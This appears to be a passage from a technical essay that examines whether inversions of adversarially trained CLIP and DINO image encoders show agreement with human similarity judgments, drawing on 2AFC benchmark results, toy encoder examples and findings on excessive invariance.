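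Croce and colleagues could reply that they mean similarity, not identity. People who can easily tell a spaniel from its mirror image will still call the two pictures alike, and would choose the mirror image over a teapot. This is a fair reply, but it implies that people give the flip a small weight rather than none. An encoder completely invariant to flips would place the mirror image at distance zero from the original. If the two candidates in a 2AFC test were an exact copy of the reference and its mirror image, people would choose the copy, but the encoder would score both as equally close to the reference.

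The weight people give to a flip also depends on the picture. A flip matters little in a photograph of a dog but a great deal in a photograph of a page of text. The premise is therefore most plausible for scenes without text, familiar faces or a meaningful left and right. Inversions of such scenes can't show whether the encoder also adjusts this weight to the picture.

### From distance zero to other distances

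Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. A match concerns only images at distance zero, while most uses of an encoder depend on how it ranks images at moderate distances.

Suppose an encoder maps a picture with two pixel values to (x₁, 10x₂), and embeddings are compared by their straight-line distance. No two pictures share an embedding, so a successful inversion always recovers the reference exactly. If the reference is (0.5, 0.5) and the candidates are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), someone who gives both pixels equal weight will find the second candidate closer, since it differs by 0.1 and the first by 0.4. In the embedding, the first candidate is closer, at distance 0.4 compared with 1 for the second.

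This encoder is too sensitive to the second pixel of its input. Inversion is poorly suited to finding such faults because it searches for image changes that leave the embedding unchanged.

The robust encoders still have this fault. Inverting the FARE version of the ConvNeXt encoder gives recognisable pictures, and Croce and colleagues found that this encoder agreed with people on 74.0 per cent of BAPPS triplets. When an attacker changed the reference image by at most 4 steps out of 255 per colour value, agreement fell to 19.0 per cent. The same attack lowered agreement on NIGHTS from 90.6 to 74.3 per cent. Schlarmann and colleagues note that an attentive user could notice a change of this size, but it would hardly make people reverse their choices so often.

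A recognisable picture suggests that adversarial training has weakened an encoder's response to faint patterns, but the BAPPS results show that much of this response can remain.

### Agreement with human choices

The 2AFC test provides separate evidence about ranking. Croce and colleagues ran it on six encoders before and after adversarial training, and trained none of them on human judgements. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each encoder made the same choice as people. In the vision transformer (ViT) names, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

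| Encoder | NIGHTS: clean | FARE | TeCoA | BAPPS: clean | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | – | 71.5 | 74.4 | – |
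| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 85.7 | 88.4 | – | 67.2 | 73.5 | – |

Adversarial training raised agreement for every encoder on both datasets. FARE reduced the ConvNeXt encoder's disagreements on NIGHTS by about a quarter, and TeCoA reduced them by two fifths. The training used only ImageNet photographs, but the encoder's agreement also rose on NIGHTS pictures from outside ImageNet's categories, from 86.1 per cent to 89.3 with FARE and 91.4 with TeCoA.

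The gains on BAPPS depend on the kind of distortion. With FARE, the ConvNeXt encoder's agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points on the colour part of the dataset, 9.5 on deblurring and 7.7 on super-resolution (the artificial sharpening of enlarged pictures), but only 0.8 on traditional distortions. Programs that deblur or enlarge pictures often leave faint artefacts, and the clean encoder may have reacted to these too strongly. If so, much of the improvement comes from reducing excess sensitivity, a fault that matched images can't show directly.

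### High agreement with noisy inversions

The robust versions of ConvNeXt CLIP and DINO return recognisable pictures and agree with people more often than the clean versions do. Comparisons between different encoders, however, don't support treating recognisable inversions as a sign of agreement with people. Clean DINO returns noise but agrees with people on 90.2 per cent of NIGHTS triplets, more than the robust ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP trained with FARE (87.2 per cent) or TeCoA (89.1 per cent).

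This comparison assumes that the robust ViT-L/14 would return recognisable pictures, as the robust ConvNeXt and DINO encoders do. It also holds only for NIGHTS, since the robust ViT-L/14 does better than clean DINO on BAPPS. But the encoders that Croce and colleagues did invert support the same point. Clean DINO and clean ConvNeXt CLIP both return noise, although DINO's agreement on NIGHTS is 3 points higher. Adversarial training made DINO return pictures instead of noise, but raised its agreement by only 0.7 points.

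Fine-tuning can also make clean CLIP's choices agree with people's without making it robust. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the ConvNeXt encoders on human choices from NIGHTS using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. The clean version then agreed with the human choices 95.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 for FARE and 95.0 for TeCoA. The clean version still scored zero under attack, so its inversions would almost certainly still be noise.

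The task in the THINGS test is to choose the odd one out of three pictures, each showing a different kind of object. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The clean ConvNeXt encoder agreed with people in 50.7 per cent of cases, the FARE version in 51.2 per cent and the TeCoA version in 48.1 per cent.

THINGS compares different kinds of objects, so it is closer to a test of meaning than NIGHTS, which varies pose, layout and number within one kind of scene. On THINGS, adversarial training with FARE barely improved the score, and training with TeCoA lowered it. The TeCoA encoder has the sharpest inversions and the best ConvNeXt score on NIGHTS, but the worst score of the three on THINGS. This weakens the claim that robust encoders are closer to people because they capture meaning better.

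FARE may still preserve meaning that the clean encoder already captured, and its THINGS score is consistent with this. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS doesn't generally seem to improve agreement on THINGS either. The versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO that Fu and colleagues tuned on NIGHTS scored between 44.3 and 49.6 per cent, all below the untuned clean ConvNeXt encoder.

### From the robust encoder back to the clean one

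The robust encoder's inversions may not describe the clean version of CLIP that most people use, because the two encoders have different weights and therefore different sets of images that share an embedding. FARE addresses this by penalising any difference between the two encoders' embeddings of the same photograph.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how well this works for the ViT-L/14 encoder on 500 ImageNet photographs. The average squared distance between the robust and clean embeddings of the same photograph was 47.6 with FARE and 292.7 with TeCoA. For comparison, an attack that changed pixel values by at most 4 steps out of 255 moved the clean encoder's embedding by a squared distance of 903.8. So on photographs, the FARE encoder stays fairly close to the original, and much closer than the TeCoA encoder does.

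Their proof that small differences preserve similarity covers a picture and a text. A similar argument works for two pictures. Write u for the clean encoder's unit-length embedding and v for the robust one's. Then

⟨v(x₁), v(x₂)⟩ − ⟨u(x₁), u(x₂)⟩ = ⟨v(x₁) − u(x₁), v(x₂)⟩ + ⟨u(x₁), v(x₂) − u(x₂)⟩.

All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity changes by at most ‖v(x₁) − u(x₁)‖ + ‖v(x₂) − u(x₂)‖. If each embedding moves by 5 per cent of its original length, each term is at most about 0.05, so the similarity changes by at most about 0.1.

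The limit is useful only if the two encoders produce similar embeddings for each picture. FARE trains for this on photographs and slightly perturbed photographs, but a recovered image is neither. Clean CLIP gives the FARE encoder's recovered images an average similarity of only 0.70 to their references. If both encoders embedded a reference identically and the FARE encoder's match were perfect, a similarity of 0.70 would mean that the two encoders' embeddings of the recovered image were about 46 degrees apart.

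Two toy encoders show how images can match under one encoder but differ under another. The clean encoder returns x₁ + x₂ + 100·x₃ and the robust one returns x₁ + x₂, where x₃ is the strength of a faint pattern. The reference image is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and a search with the robust encoder recovers the image (0.3, 0.7, 0.003). The robust encoder returns 1 for both images, while the clean encoder returns 1 for the reference and 1.3 for the recovered image. If x₃ were 0 in the recovered image, the clean encoder would also return 1 for both.

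Conclusions about what an embedding contains therefore transfer more easily from the robust encoder to the clean one than conclusions about what an encoder ignores. If both encoders give a photograph the same list of numbers, and inverting the robust encoder recovers a sign in the photograph from that list, the sign must have left some trace in the clean embedding too. But a flipped spaniel that matches for the robust encoder may not match for the clean one. The match suggests the hypothesis that the clean encoder also ignores the flip, which can be tested by flipping the original photograph and encoding both versions with the clean encoder. FARE's objective is more relevant to that comparison, because both pictures are photographs.

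### When robustness goes too far

Even ordinary networks are too invariant to some changes that matter to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that they could change the content that determines an image's class without changing a network's hidden activations. This worked for almost any image in ImageNet or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

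They identify the standard training loss for classifiers as one reason. It rewards a network for choosing the right class, so once some features are enough for that, the loss does little to make the network record others. CLIP's loss has the same form, with the captions in a batch in place of the classes.

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct answer but not the network's prediction. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such changes small enough to fall within the range for which some models are provably robust. Human labellers assigned the altered images to a different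 class, but the proof guaranteed that the models' predictions would stay the same.

FARE can produce the same conflict. Suppose two training photographs are identical except that one has a faint watermark, 4 steps out of 255 lighter than its background. Each photograph is then a permitted perturbation of the other, so the loss pulls the new embedding of each towards the old embeddings of both. For this pair alone, the loss is smallest when both new embeddings are at the midpoint of the old ones. The robust encoder would then not encode the watermark, even if the clean encoder did.

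Few details that matter to people are this faint. But Engstrom and colleagues observe that adversarial training also changes how a network responds to images far outside the permitted range. It could therefore also remove distinctions that are easier to see, and some results from Schlarmann and colleagues are consistent with that. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of pictures that the ViT-L/14 encoder classified correctly by comparing them with text. The last two rows give scores for LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures, with each encoder.

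| Task | Clean CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General object categories | 83.3 | 84.7 | 78.4 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 58.1 | 38.4 |
| Aircraft types | 31.8 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
| General questions | 74.5 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| Questions about text in pictures | 37.1 | 27.6 | 20.7 |

Performance fell little on general categories but a great deal on distinctions between similar cars, flowers and aircraft. The FARE version also lost about a quarter of its score on text, compared with a twelfth on general questions. Robust encoders may therefore be worse than clean ones at reading text, even if they preserve it well enough for it to reappear in selected inversions.

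Besides causing excess invariance, adversarial training may have moved the embeddings away from the texts or from what LLaVA had learned to interpret, without giving different pictures the same embedding. Searching for images with images avoids this problem. Croce and colleagues used each ConvNeXt encoder to find other photographs of the same landmark, and measured mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right photographs come first. On the medium-difficulty Paris collection, the clean encoder scored 74.6, the FARE version 64.1 and the TeCoA version 58.8. On the corresponding Oxford collection, the scores were 44.7, 42.2 and 34.1. The lower scores are consistent with a loss of fine detail, although a robust encoder could also do worse because it gives more weight to irrelevant differences such as viewpoint.

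The improvement on NIGHTS is the best evidence against a general loss of detail, because an encoder that no longer recorded pose, layout and number would be very unlikely to match human similarity judgments more often. Adversarial training seems to weaken some distinctions that matter to people and strengthen others relative to noise, so its net effect depends on the task.

### Photographs that CLIP confuses

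Excess invariance also appears in pairs of images that no optimiser has altered. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have similar embeddings in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2. The researchers looked for visible differences within each pair, wrote questions about them, and put the questions to systems that combine a language model with an image encoder. A system scored only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly, which made guessing less likely to succeed. All the systems tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

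A system's failure on a pair doesn't by itself prove that CLIP's embedding lacks the detail, since the language model may have failed to use it. Disagreement between CLIP and DINOv2 is more direct evidence, but it can reveal only differences that DINOv2 detects, so the search misses pairs that both encoders treat as similar.

Some pairs of images look clearly different to people but have similar CLIP embeddings. Someone could plausibly give these images to an encoder, so nobody can dismiss them as products of an unusual search, as they might an inverted image. The pairs also show similarity that inversion can miss, because their embeddings are close but not identical. An inversion that reaches a similarity of 0.995 to its target might still distinguish two images whose similarity is 0.95, so it would not reveal that the encoder places them close together.

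If clean CLIP gives two photographs almost the same embedding, FARE is unlikely to separate them, because it trains the robust encoder towards almost the same target for both. One could check this by encoding known pairs of this kind with the robust encoder. If it also places them close together, one could invert one photograph from each pair many times, accepting any image whose embedding is at least as close to that photograph's as the partner's is. Some of the resulting images should show the distinguishing detail as it appears in the partner. If none do, the search is missing a kind of image that the encoder is known to place nearby.
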